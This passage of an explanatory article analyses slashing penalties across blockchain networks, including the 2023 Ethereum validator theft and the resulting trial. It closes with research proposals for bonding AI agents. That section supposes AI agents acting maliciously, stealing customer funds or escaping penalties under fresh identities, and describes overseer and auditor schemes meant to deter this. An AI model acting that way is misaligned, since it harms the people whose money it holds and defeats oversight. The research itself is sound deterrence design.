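The network detected the offence quickly. Unchained reported that Ethereum had slashed the validator, and quoted Mudit Gupta, security chief of the blockchain company Polygon, who compared a $25 million profit with a $1,800 penalty and said he would "take that trade".

Gupta's figure matches the initial penalty at the time, which was 1 ETH. Later penalties and missed rewards would have added about 0.15 ETH, judging by Launchnodes' accident that October. The table compares several possible losses with the lower estimate of the gain, using Gupta's implied price of $1,800 per ETH.

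| Possible loss | ETH | Dollars | How many times larger the gain was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashing under the rules of April 2023 | 1.15 | $2,070 | 9,700 |
| The validator's whole stake | 32 | $57,600 | 350 |
| The stake of all 16 validators | 512 | $921,600 | 22 |
| Slashing under today's rules | 0.06 | $108 | 185,000 |

Slashing deters an offence only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Here the chance of punishment was close to 100%, but the gain was still almost 10,000 times the expected loss. Even taking the validator's entire stake would not have been enough, because deterrence required a penalty of more than 11,000 ETH, the combined stake of about 350 validators.

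How much a proposer can steal depends on what other people have put in the block, but it can lose only its own stake. A validator with 32 ETH may handle trades worth millions. Ethereum can't close this gap by slashing a larger percentage of the stake, since it can't take more than 100%.

The correlation penalty didn't help either. It was zero because the validator had offended alone, so a planned theft drew the same correlation penalty as a single badly configured machine. Only the initial penalty was meant for this kind of case. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, it was intended to make getting slashed for any reason "somewhat costly" for validators. Ethereum has since cut that penalty by more than 99%, which was sensible for accidents but makes a deliberate offence by one validator almost free.

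A software fix did more than the penalty to prevent a repeat. Relays began installing it less than 12 hours after the theft, and it made them reveal a block only after successfully publishing it. D'Amato and Neuder concluded that the original method no longer worked. A more general version was still possible, but it was much harder because the proposer would have to win a race against the relay's block.

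The repairs hurt some honest validators. Relays also began refusing requests that arrived more than two seconds into a slot, then relaxed the limit to three seconds because some honest proposers were missing their turns. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* says the changes contributed to a brief period of instability on 6 April, when the network discarded more of its newest blocks than usual.

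On 21 April the attacker contacted three people working on Ethereum's security and disclosed a second way to exploit conflicting blocks. In return, the attacker asked to be called "low-carb-crusader" instead of "sandwich the ripper". Miller confirms in *Disclosure*, using Flashbots' relay logs, that nobody had used the second method. The attacker had just accepted one slashing in exchange for $20 million, so fear of another probably wasn't why they didn't use it, though we don't know the actual reason.

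### The prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers

In May 2024, US authorities arrested two MIT-educated brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, on charges of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Each charge carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. The US Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* called the scheme the first of its kind and said the brothers had planned it for months. The defense argued that their trading strategy was legitimate.

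The brothers' alleged preparations suggest that they worried more about arrest than about slashing. Prosecutors said that they had set up shell companies, hidden their identities, and searched online for extradition procedures and for the crimes in the indictment. None of this could have protected the validator from slashing, which works just as well on an anonymous account. If the allegations are accurate, the brothers treated slashing as a minor business expense, and the risk of arrest did not stop them either.

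The trial lasted three weeks. On 7 November 2025, Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial because the jurors could not agree after three days of deliberation (Bloomberg, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Prosecutors asked for a second trial as early as February 2026 (Bloomberg, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025).

On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers on all charges and closed the case without a second trial. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. The brothers' validator had signed a summary with two falsified fields, but the relay never looked at those fields, so in Clarke's words they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The money laundering charge failed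 too, because without a fraud there were no proceeds to launder.

Clarke also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". But according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled only on whether the evidence, read as favorably to the government as possible, could support these charges. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law.

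Some lawyers welcomed the decision because it rejected what they called the prosecution's "honest validator" theory. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had worried that the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. After this ruling, breaking one of Ethereum's rules does not seem to be enough for wire fraud, even if doing so earns the offender millions.

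The acquittal probably makes a similar theft look less risky, though two and a half years of criminal proceedings are themselves a considerable penalty. It is less reassuring for anyone planning to split the ledger. An exchange pays out dollars because it believes a payment is final, so prosecutors would find it much easier to show that deceiving the exchange about that payment mattered.

The case also makes the years since 2023 harder to interpret. Relays fixed the fault within hours, and from May 2024 anyone considering a similar theft knew that the first known culprits were facing prison. If nobody has repeated the theft, the fix and the threat of prison are both more likely explanations than slashing.

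### Networks without automatic slashing

Solana launched in March 2020 and has never had automatic slashing. In more than six years, no Solana validator is known to have carried out a double-signing attack. The best-known incident, in which duplicate blocks caused the outage of September 2022, was an accident.

Solana's record is some evidence against Kannan and Deb's bribery model, in which corrupting a network without slashing costs almost nothing. If attacks were that cheap, we might expect someone to have tried one on a network this valuable. Something other than automatic penalties must have been enough to deter attackers so far.

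In an article published by a16z crypto, Kannan and Deb write that many networks avoid trouble because they have a close community or strong leaders, rely on a few reputable and legally regulated operators, or have most of their stake in a few hands. They don't think these conditions are a satisfactory foundation for a large open network, but the conditions do complicate the comparison. About 20 validators hold a third of Solana's stake, and an outsider would have to bribe established businesses, any of which could report the attempt to the police.

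Solana's validators could also use social slashing. They have never done so, but an attacker can't be sure they wouldn't. An attacker could also gain more on Ethereum, because its ledger holds far more assets.

No double-signing attack on Cardano or Avalanche is widely known either. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people have less reason to collect proof of double-signing when nobody can use it to claim a penalty. Solana's record is a little easier to check because, according to Helius, a bot run by Solana co-founder Michael Vines publicly tracked validators that voted for a competing branch too soon. Validators rarely did this by accident, because the standard software prevents it.

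The penalties that Solana's developers have discussed would not stop a theft like the one in April 2023. If s is the weighted share of stake that has offended, the proposed loss is

(3 × max(0, s − 1%))².

Duplicate blocks count ten times as much as bad votes. Even so, a validator with less than 0.1% of the stake that signed two blocks would lose nothing if nobody else offended around the same time. The developers want to spare operators who make isolated mistakes, but a thief acting alone would escape the penalty in the same way.

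### The Cosmos flaw of 2019

For a short time in 2019, stakeholders on the Cosmos Hub could escape slashing altogether. The Hub waived its unbonding period for stake assigned to a validator outside the active group, to avoid locking up the coins of people whose validator had never been admitted. This let stakeholders move coins from an active validator to an inactive one and withdraw them immediately, in a single transaction.

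A validator could therefore have withdrawn its own deposit and then double-signed, leaving its delegators to pay the penalty. Someone reported the flaw on 28 May 2019, and an emergency upgrade fixed it three days later.

Tendermint, the company that developed the Hub's core technology, confirmed in its *Critical CosmosSDK Security Advisory* (2019) that someone had already used the flaw beyond the original demonstration by the person who reported it. The company thought that several people had probably known about the flaw. Investigators wrote a program to search the ledger back to 22 April. Within a few hours it had found four real cases and five false alarms, but two or three of the real cases were probably tests by the person who reported the flaw. After 24 hours the program had flagged about 22 events, including more false alarms.

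The advisory gives no final number of real cases. CoinDesk's *Tendermint Says Last Month's Cosmos Vulnerability Exposed Security Loophole* quoted the 22 events without mentioning the false alarms, so its readers could easily have overestimated the damage. However, the search did not cover the first few weeks after the Hub's launch in March, so it may have missed some cases.

Tendermint reported no double-signing by anyone who had used the flaw. The Hub's first slashing for double-signing came about a month after the fix and resulted from a misconfiguration. So at least one person apparently knew how to avoid the penalty but used the flaw only to withdraw money early.

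These people had an expected loss of zero under the deterrence condition, and there was still no attack. But they were few, and most may have been ordinary delegators with no validator to misuse. A single validator also had nothing to gain by double-signing on a two-month-old network. Lack of motive explains the episode better than any theory about penalties.

### Other deliberate offences

The April 2023 theft is the only well-documented case of a validator double-signing for profit. There could be others among the unexplained slashings. Helius counted 111 double-signing penalties on 57 networks in the Cosmos family, but totals like this do not show why a validator signed twice.

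Some downtime is deliberate too. The same networks had imposed 12,143 penalties for downtime of all kinds, and Helius notes that some validators accept the fine as a cost of voluntarily shutting down, though it doesn't say how many. At a rate of 0.01%, a validator with a million tokens loses 100. If the operator owns 50,000 of those tokens, it loses 5 and its delegators lose the other 95. An operator leaving the business may well prefer losing 5 tokens to the trouble of closing properly.

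The operators who knowingly broke the voting rules on the Holesky test network were trying to save the ledger. The designers of slashing had assumed that anyone who deliberately signed conflicting votes would be trying to split it.

None of the well-documented slashings on Ethereum, Cosmos or Polkadot involved a stolen key. This isn't very surprising, because a thief earns nothing from a slashing unless the owner pays a ransom or the thief has bet against the owner. An owner who paid would have little reason to announce it, so successful extortion might leave no public trace.

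### Small thefts and large attacks

One case shows that slashing can fail to deter a small, profitable offence, but not that validators ignore the penalty in general. Some may have decided that signing twice for a few hundred dollars wasn't worth losing 1 ETH, and there would be no record of their decision.

The Pectra upgrade offers a rough test of whether the size of the penalty matters. In May 2025 it reduced the cost of a lone slashing from a little over 1 ETH to about 0.06 ETH. If the old penalty had been deterring many validators, slashings should have increased afterward.

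| Period | Validators slashed | Per month | Per month without the 40 slashed on 10 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to May 2025 | 70 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| May 2025 to June 2026 | 89 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

The increase comes entirely from one day, when Ankr's mistake accounted for 39 of the 40 slashings. Without that day, the rate fell slightly. The totals are small and come from three different trackers, so they could hide a modest change in either direction. But cutting the cost of an offence by roughly 94% did not produce a visible wave of offences. Most operators probably avoid slashing because it disrupts their business and looks bad to customers, and because they usually have nothing to gain from an offence.

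We can't infer from this record whether slashing would deter an attack by a third of the stake. The correlation penalty would then take up to 100% of each attacker's balance, billions of dollars in total. Attackers undeterred by a 1 ETH penalty might be deterred by a loss that large, but nobody has tested this.

Failed attempts would be useful evidence because they would show that people wanted to attack but could not recruit enough help. None are known, and there may never be any to find. If Chung and Liu-Zhang are right, careful attackers can learn whether they have enough partners before anyone signs anything punishable, so a plot abandoned for fear of slashing would leave no record.

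Solana, a large network, has run for years without automatic slashing and has had no known double-signing attacks. We can't tell from this whether Ethereum, which has more to steal, would also have avoided them without slashing. If Solana does introduce penalties, the answer won't become much clearer, because its number of known attacks is already zero and can't fall.

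## Penalties for faults that cannot be proved automatically

Two conflicting signatures prove double-signing, but bad work is harder to prove. If an operator returns a damaged video or a wrong answer to a database query, its signature proves who sent the result but not that the result is bad. Someone has to measure or judge the work, and the possibility of mistakes brings back the risk of false accusations.

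Networks have tried repeating the work to compare results, appointing arbitrators, holding votes among token holders, and letting a committee cancel penalties.

### Repeating the work on Livepeer

Livepeer is a marketplace where broadcasters pay operators to convert live video into the formats that viewers' devices need. Operators stake the network's currency, LPT. Livepeer's *Slashing Conditions During Testnet Soft Launch* listed four offences, including failing a check on a converted segment and failing to request a required check.

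The simplest check is to convert the same segment again and see whether the two files are identical. This works only if every honest machine produces the same file. Livepeer explains in a later verification plan that ordinary processors could do this with some loss of speed. The original design relied on Truebit, a system for checking computations outside the blockchain, but trusted machines did the checking temporarily when the network began.

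Livepeer's Streamflow upgrade then let operators use graphics chips, which were much faster. Different chips compress video differently, and they have too few settings to make their output identical. Two honest operators can therefore return videos that look alike but contain different data, and a strict comparison would treat one of them as an offender. Livepeer disabled slashing with that upgrade.

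Broadcasters could instead check samples with a machine-learning model trained to spot tampering, and stop using any operator that failed. The checks delayed their streams and took computing power that many broadcasters lacked. Other broadcasters also received no warning about operators that failed.

Livepeer's plan would replace this with two checks. In the faster one, a broadcaster would send the same segment to a trusted operator and some untrusted ones. Each would return a fingerprint of its video, designed to stay similar if the picture looks the same, and the broadcaster would drop any operator whose fingerprint didn't match the trusted operator's. The slower check would examine a sample of segments, perhaps 1%, after they had gone out to viewers. If one failed, the broadcaster would keep the original, the converted version and the operator's signature as evidence for an arbitrator.

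Even a good check would produce many false alarms at this volume. An operator converting one continuous stream in two-second segments handles 43,200 segments a day, so sampling 1% of them means 432 checks. If the check failed one good segment in 1,000, an honest operator would face a false alarm about every two days. The plan therefore called for a person to review flagged videos before anyone filed a dispute. The accuser would also have to stake some LPT, and would lose it if the arbitrator sided with the operator.

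The plan did not settle who the arbitrator would be. Candidates included an elected council, a vote of the network's stakeholders and Kleros, an online court with paid jurors. Livepeer's guide for delegators says that slashing is still inactive. *Core Mechanisms* describes slashing for invalid results and downtime as though it were in force, but the delegators' guide is more explicit and fits the history better. If it is right, Livepeer currently imposes no penalties for bad work, and a careless operator mainly risks losing customers. According to *Core Mechanisms*, operators that offer AI services on Livepeer don't need to stake anything.

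Livepeer's early rules also nearly led to false accusations, even though software could check the offence. An operator that claimed payment twice for the same segment could lose 3% of its stake, and whoever reported it received 5% of the penalty. samczsun explains in *The Livepeer Slashing Vulnerability* that the program never checked whether the two claims were different, so anyone could submit an operator's honest claim twice and have the operator slashed.

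Ten such reports would have cut the largest operator's stake from about 1.1 million LPT to 800,000, and 50 would have cut it to about 240,000. The attacker would have earned roughly 43,000 LPT in rewards. According to Livepeer's *Transcoder Slashing Vulnerability Retrospective*, nobody had exploited the bug. Neither an audit nor a year and a half of real use had uncovered it. The developers paused the network, fixed the bug with one line of code and restarted about nine hours after the report.

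### Arbitrators at The Graph

The Graph pays operators, called indexers, to organize blockchain data into datasets, called subgraphs, that other programs can search. To collect its reward, an indexer submits a proof of indexing, a short code calculated from the data and the indexer's address. Two honest indexers therefore submit different codes for the same data, but anyone who has the data can work out what each code should be.

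On The Graph, anyone can challenge a code submitted by an indexer, and arbitrators then accept the dispute, reject it or declare a draw. *Graph Disputes CLI*, a guide to an older tool for filing disputes, puts the penalty at 2.5% of the indexer's stake, half of which goes to the accuser. *GIP-0007* proposed separate percentages for bad proofs and for wrong answers to queries, because the two kinds of work carry different risks of error.

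The Graph's arbitration charter encourages arbitrators to declare a draw, in which the indexer keeps its stake, if they think a wrong code came from a fault in The Graph's software or in the blockchain client that supplied the data. Such a fault is hard to distinguish from carelessness or fraud, as The Graph's *Request for information about disputes #GDR-24* illustrates.

In that case, from late 2024, an indexer had submitted the same code eight times for one subgraph. Repeating a code suggests that an indexer has stopped processing new data but is still collecting rewards. Twelve other indexers were processing the subgraph without trouble. The accused indexer said the official software had submitted the codes automatically, and produced logs showing that it had stopped on an error. The indexer also suspected a trial version of a blockchain client had supplied bad data.

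The indexer had collected about 31 GRT, The Graph's currency, for the disputed work and had about 126,000 GRT at stake. It accused the other side of trying to take 120,000 GRT over a reward of 30. The penalty would have been 2.5% of its stake, or about 3,150 GRT, which is much less than 120,000 but still about 100 times the reward. The accuser stood to gain about 1,575 GRT and had put up a deposit of 10,000 GRT, which it would lose if the arbitrators rejected the dispute. Ignoring draws, filing a dispute on those terms is worthwhile only for someone at least 86% sure of winning.

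Other indexers disagreed about who was responsible. One argued that indexers choose their data sources and are responsible for the output. Another replied that even well-established clients can miss blocks, and that an operator supporting dozens of networks can't watch every dataset.

The arbitrators could not tell whether the fault lay in The Graph's software or in the data, so they declared a draw. They also proposed giving an indexer seven days to deal with a discrepancy once they notify it. After that, new wrong codes could lead to slashing.

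The arbitrators have since applied this rule to P2P, the staking company whose validators went offline on Kusama in 2021. In The Graph's *Request for Information about Disputes #GDR-47*, P2P's code conflicted with the results of at least five other indexers. P2P had used the official software and got the same code when it checked again. The arbitrators traced the error back 226 epochs, or more than seven months, but still couldn't rule out a software bug. They declared a draw and gave P2P seven days to repair its data.

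The indexer from the 2024 case also benefited from the rule. The Graph's *Request for Information about Disputes #GDR-49* describes how three of the indexer's subgraphs went wrong at the same block and later recovered together, which pointed to a problem with its equipment or data source. The indexer never replied to the arbitrators, but they declared a draw because it had already fixed the problem and they saw no sign of bad faith. The rule protects honest operators, but it also lets a careless one commit several kinds of fault without being penalized for the first of each kind.

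Arbitrators have been much stricter about copying. The Graph's *Request for Information about Disputes #GDR-41* describes an indexer that had processed only 44% of the blocks it was supposed to cover. In July 2025, it submitted the same code that another indexer had submitted about three and a half hours earlier. The code depends on the indexer's address, so an exact match is almost as conclusive as two conflicting signatures, and the arbitrators accepted the dispute.

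The same indexer faced another copying charge in The Graph's *Request for Information about Disputes #GDR-46*. The indexer explained candidly what had happened, and the arbitrators agreed that the documentation needed to be clearer, but they accepted that dispute too. In *Request for information about disputes #GDR-28*, the arbitrators slashed an indexer for submitting a code for a block it had not yet reached.

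Arbitrators can also act against conduct that no specific rule covers. In The Graph's *Request for information about disputes #GDR-15*, they found that an indexer had tried to influence honest indexers by deliberately manipulating curation, the system that signals which subgraphs are worth indexing. They based the decision on the charter's general purpose. An automatic rule would probably have missed this scheme, but operators can't easily predict decisions made on such general grounds.

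Arbitrating disputes takes a lot of work. The Graph's forum page *About the Arbitration category* lists 22 new case numbers between October 2024 and July 2025, compared with 16 before then, and the numbers have since reached at least 49. Each case number represents a request for information, not a penalty, and The Graph doesn't seem to publish a total of slashings. In November 2024, The Graph enlarged its arbitration council and set up a task force to help investigate disputes.

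### Voting with the majority

Kleros and UMA settle disputes by vote and reward voters who agree with the majority. Kleros selects jurors from people who have staked its currency, and a larger stake improves the chance of selection. Jurors in the minority lose part of their stake to those in the majority.

UMA decides disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on elections, wars and other events. Anyone who has staked UMA's currency can vote, and larger holdings carry more weight. Stakers lose some of their stake if they vote against the majority or don't vote at all. Honest voters can do either, so the number of penalties is a poor measure of dishonesty.

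Suppose a voter gains r for agreeing with the majority and loses ℓ for disagreeing. If the voter thinks there is a chance p that the majority will choose Yes, the expected payoffs are

Yes: p × r − (1 − p) × ℓ

No: (1 − p) × r − p × ℓ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2p − 1)(r + ℓ), so voting Yes pays better whenever p is above 50%. The formula doesn't include the voter's own opinion of the correct answer. Someone who is 90% sure the answer is No, but sees a 70% chance of a majority for Yes, will earn more on average by voting Yes, and a larger penalty strengthens this incentive.

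Kleros and UMA expect voters to settle on the truth because it should be the easiest answer for strangers to predict. They rely on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. For example, two people who have to meet in New York but can't communicate might both choose Times Square at noon because it is an obvious choice. Livepeer's plan to use jurors relied on the same idea, since anyone should be able to see that a video has been tampered with.

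*Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) objects that cases with an obvious answer seldom reach a vote, because the parties would already have settled. This is less convincing for prediction markets, where someone about to lose a large bet may dispute even a clear result. A better objection is that the obvious answer can be wrong. If voters expect most others to share a prejudice or misread a question, they earn more by voting the same way. Kleros hides votes until the end, which stops jurors from copying each other's votes but not from guessing them.

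In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled the bet as Yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Traders accused a holder with about a quarter of the votes of forcing the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome had gone against its users' expectations but paid no refunds.

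If one holder cast a quarter of the votes for Yes, Yes still needed about a third of the remaining votes to win. Some of the other Yes voters may have thought an informal agreement was enough, while others may have expected Yes to win and voted for it to avoid a penalty. We can't tell their reasons from the votes. Anyone who voted No because there was no signed deal was on the losing side, and UMA's rule penalizes that vote just as it would a dishonest one.

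A large holder who has bet heavily on the outcome may also gain more from swinging the vote than they could lose in penalties. If they succeed, they are in the majority and lose nothing, and the penalty falls on the people who voted against them. So the rule rewards voters for predicting the majority, and it rewards truth only when voters expect most of the others to choose the truth too.

### EigenLayer and the power to veto

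EigenLayer's system for reusing staked ETH has had slashing since April 2025, but it is unclear whether any service has yet used it to punish a real offence. EigenLayer has no common procedure for contested faults. P2P's *EigenLayer Risk FAQ* explains that each service decides what triggers a penalty, what evidence it needs and how to enforce it. The triggers can include downtime and bad configuration. P2P warns that the losses are not refundable, so an operator needs a way to contest a penalty before it takes effect.

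People who delegate to an operator also have to watch which services it joins. According to EigenCloud's *Slashable Stake Risks*, stake they have already delegated can become slashable when the operator commits it to a new service. Some services can now redistribute slashed stake instead of destroying it. This could compensate people harmed by a fault, but it also gives whoever receives the money a reason to support weak accusations. Livepeer's accusers would have received only 5% of the penalty, which was enough to make false reports very profitable.

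A service that correctly identifies an attack must still decide how much each attacker should lose. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies attackers who divide their stake among several accounts to reduce the penalty. Suppose an attack needs 100 ETH and the attacker has 150. If the service takes the whole stake of any account that attacks, the attacker can use one account with 100 ETH for the attack and keep the other 50 safe in a second account.

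One remedy is to subtract the stake that the attack didn't need from each account's penalty. An attacker with a single account then loses 100 ETH, so hiding the other 50 no longer helps. But if the attacker uses two accounts with 75 ETH each, the service subtracts the unneeded 50 ETH from both penalties, and the attacker loses 25 ETH per account, or 50 in total. Taking the same percentage from every attacking account prevents this trick, but attackers may still gain by keeping some stake out of an attack on several services at once. Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule can prevent both kinds of splitting, although a service can limit the second trick by approving new accounts before they join.

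A veto committee can stop a penalty that rests on a bad judgment. On Tangle, another network where staked operators run services, an operator can dispute a proposed slash by posting a bond and sending evidence to an administrator. Tangle's documentation recommends giving this role to a group. If the administrator cancels the slash before a deadline, the operator gets the bond back. If the administrator does nothing, the network carries out the slash and the operator also loses the bond.

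Inaction protected the accused in the vote on proposal 818, but on Tangle it favors the accuser, so an operator with good evidence can still lose its stake if the administrator is slow. This makes operators depend heavily on a committee whose members may have little to gain from reading the evidence carefully.

### When the overseer can slash without proof

The risk of a false accusation is greatest when one party can both declare a fault and impose the penalty. This can happen with preconfirmations, which are early promises to include a transaction in a future block. A trader might pay for one to avoid waiting for the next Ethereum block, and the company or validator that makes the promise may have to post a deposit.

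If a validator breaks a promise to put a transaction in a particular position, the fault is easy to prove, because anyone can compare the signed promise with the block. A broken promise to include the transaction anywhere takes more work to prove, because the accuser has to show that it is missing from every block up to the deadline. *SoK: Preconfirmations* (Stouka, McMenamin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these cases with an "idleness fault", in which a provider receives valid requests but doesn't answer them.

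An idle provider, like an offline validator, signs nothing that could prove its fault, so some designs appoint an overseer to watch providers and report those that fail to respond. If the role is open to anyone, overseers must supply conclusive evidence, but an appointed overseer may only need to sign the accusation. Stouka and colleagues warn that a malicious overseer could then slash an innocent provider.

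An honest overseer could make a similar mistake when two parties share the work. A validator may hire another company to promise users, on its behalf, that their transactions will be included in a block. If the company doesn't pass on the list of those transactions in time, the validator will publish a block without them, and users will see only that someone broke a promise. Stouka and colleagues suggest that a relay record which transactions the validator knew about. This could protect the validator from a penalty for the company's failure, provided the relay reports honestly.

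They also discuss penalties that don't destroy stake, such as freezing it or temporarily barring a provider. These suit uncertain cases better, because a provider that is later cleared can get its stake back, though not the income it lost in the meantime.

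## Penalty schemes proposed for AI agents

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks such as booking travel, running code or buying data from another agent with little supervision. As people give them money and passwords, some researchers have proposed a version of slashing in which an agent or its owner puts up a deposit and forfeits it for bad behavior. Much of an agent's work is as hard to judge as a converted video, so these schemes share the problems of Livepeer and The Graph as well as those of Ethereum.

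### Bonds, contracts and test scores

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes the most direct version of slashing for AI agents. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first emerge from many narrower agents trading their skills. It proposes confining such agents to a supervised market. Before a high-consequence task, an agent would deposit a bond with a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would send the bond to an insurance pool or to whoever was harmed.

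The bond is one of many safeguards in the paper. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to its legal owner, including agents created by other agents. Several independent bodies of human overseers could investigate and intervene, and insurance would cover harm that nobody could attribute to a single agent. AI judges would have to come from independent organizations, pass strict performance tests and resist manipulation.

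A second DeepMind paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), proposes that when one agent hires another, their contract should set out the requirements, how they will be checked and automatic penalties for a breach. Suppose an agent hires another to write a program for $200, and the programmer deposits $100. If the hirer doesn't object during the dispute period, the job counts as done. To object, the hirer must also deposit $100. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether to release the programmer's deposit or slash it.

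The matching deposit discourages false complaints, which the paper lists as a way to ruin a competitor's reputation. If the winner took the loser's deposit, an accuser could expect to profit from a complaint with any chance of winning above 50%, whereas the accuser in the 2024 dispute at The Graph needed to be 86% sure. The contract would also protect the agent doing the work by compensating it for cancelled jobs and giving it a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events.

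The third scheme, *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026), ties an agent's permissions to three tests of whether it follows instructions when the text is shortened, resists made-up facts, and revises an ethical judgment when challenged. The lowest result sets the agent's tier, so a strong result on one test can't make up for a weak one on another. Higher tiers allow bigger contracts, and the highest allow an agent to create sub-agents or modify itself.

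One way to enforce the tiers is a "compute bond", in which an agent would deposit computing time or credits and lose them if it broke a contract or dropped a tier. Baxi leaves the detailed design for later work. An agent can drop a tier without harming anyone, because its scores shrink with time and it can fail a random audit. If scores shrank by 1% a day, an agent that scored 0.9 would fall below a threshold of 0.8 after 12 days and need a new test. In this respect, a compute bond is closer to a downtime penalty than to a double-signing penalty.

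### Paying people to check AI reasoning

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that penalizes the auditors who check an AI model's work. The network splits the model's written reasoning into steps and sends each step to a panel. Ordinary programs check arithmetic, language models check routine logic, and human experts take the hardest cases. In an expanded version (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), auditors would also approve risky actions by AI agents, such as deleting files or transferring money.

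Human auditors put up a stake and vote to pass or fail each item. An auditor who agrees with the panel's consensus earns a reward R. One who disagrees earns nothing, and with probability s also loses a penalty P. If an auditor's error rate is e, the expected payoff per item is

(1 − e) × R − e × P × s.

Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty 10 and the chance of slashing after an error 50%. An auditor with a 10% error rate earns

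0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.4

per item. At a 20% error rate, the same auditor loses 0.2. The table compares these terms with an example from Huang and colleagues, in which the reward is 6 and the penalty 8.

| Auditor's error rate | Reward 1, penalty 10 | Reward 6, penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 20% | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The stricter terms drive out anyone with an error rate above 17%. Huang and colleagues assume that human experts get 30% of these hard cases wrong, so the experts would leave. Their own terms keep the experts, but auditors break even at an error rate of 60%, so one who tossed a coin and agreed with the panel half the time would still make a profit.

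To reduce this problem, the scheme gives each auditor a reputation score that rises with agreement and falls with disagreement, and a lower score makes slashing more likely. The 50% in the table is the highest chance of slashing in the example, and it applies to an auditor with no reputation left. Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest auditor who checks 1,440 items in a day has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of losing money, while a malicious one is almost certain to lose money. Both results assume that errors are independent and that malicious auditors always disagree with the panel.

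The second assumption looks doubtful once we work through the voting rule. An item passes if auditors with at least 66% of the panel's stake approve it, which means four out of five if their stakes are equal. In one example, 10% of the human auditors are malicious and the rest have a 30% error rate, so each vote on a sound item is correct with probability

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.

Huang and colleagues report that the panel passes a sound item 84.7% of the time, but their formula gives about 39%. A panel of nine would pass about 56% of sound items, but a very large panel would reject almost all of them, because an average of 63% of votes would be correct, which is below the 66% threshold.

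If "consensus" means the panel's verdict, this rule can pay a careless auditor more than an accurate one. An auditor who correctly passed sound items would match the verdict only 53% of the time and earn about 1.3 per item on the example's terms. One who marked every item as failing without reading it would match 84% of the time and earn about 4.4. Test items with known answers, which the expanded paper also proposes, could expose such an auditor, as could a lower threshold. The example still shows that a slashing rule can easily penalize accurate work when the checkers are often wrong.

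### When a larger stake weakens discipline

A bigger deposit may make an agent behave better, but it also makes honest work more expensive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles customers' money and builds up a reputation. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of what it holds, lose its deposit and start again under an identity that is new or has a poor reputation.

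Suppose customers entrust $10,000 to an agent, which could steal half of it. Its fee is 5%, a new identity costs $200, and locking up money costs 2% of the amount per period. If we look only at the current period and ignore the cost of doing good work, a stake of about $4,390 makes the two choices equal:

theft: 5,000 − 4,390 − 200 = $410

honest work: 500 − 0.02 × 4,390 ≈ $412.

In this comparison a larger stake always helps. Over many periods it may not, because the honest agent pays to lock up its stake every time, whereas a thief loses it once. Let a be the cost of locking up a dollar for one period, and β the value today of a dollar received next period. If reputation changes very slowly and a new identity attracts almost no business, the payoffs in the model imply that an extra dollar of stake strengthens discipline only if

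a / (1 − β) < 1.

The left side is the present value of all future costs of locking that dollar. If β is 0.99 and locking costs 0.5% per period, those costs add up to 50 cents, so the extra dollar makes theft less attractive. If locking costs 2% per period, they add up to $2, so it makes theft more attractive.

This is because the model's honest agent never retires and gets its deposit back. A deposit that earns nothing and is never returned is worth little to its owner, so the threat of losing it is weak. Ethereum avoids this by paying rewards on stake and letting validators withdraw. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a market for agents could also pay a return on deposits, perhaps by investing them.

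They also prove that a larger stake never increases the total value of the agent's business. An owner with less to gain from a good reputation may spend less on quality, so a stake could discourage theft while encouraging sloppy work.

A better record gives an agent more future income to lose, but it also leads customers to trust the agent with more money that it could steal. Gatta and colleagues find conditions under which the second effect is stronger, so the temptation to steal grows as the agent's record improves. Their model assumes that every theft leads to slashing and that honest agents never lose their stakes by mistake. If the overseer made mistakes, deposits would deter theft less and cost honest agents more.

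### Has anyone slashed an AI agent?

Two proposed Ethereum standards provide the basic parts of a working market for AI agents. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, provides public registries of agents' identities, customer feedback and outside checks on their work. The standard leaves penalties to each service, which could use those checks to decide when to slash an agent. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. If the work is rejected, the customer gets a refund and the agent isn't paid, but the agent is not slashed.

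It is unclear whether any service built on these standards has required a deposit from an agent and then taken it. The proposals discussed here are at an earlier stage. Baxi says that simulations or a pilot are still needed, and *Distributional AGI Safety* describes many of its measures as undeveloped.

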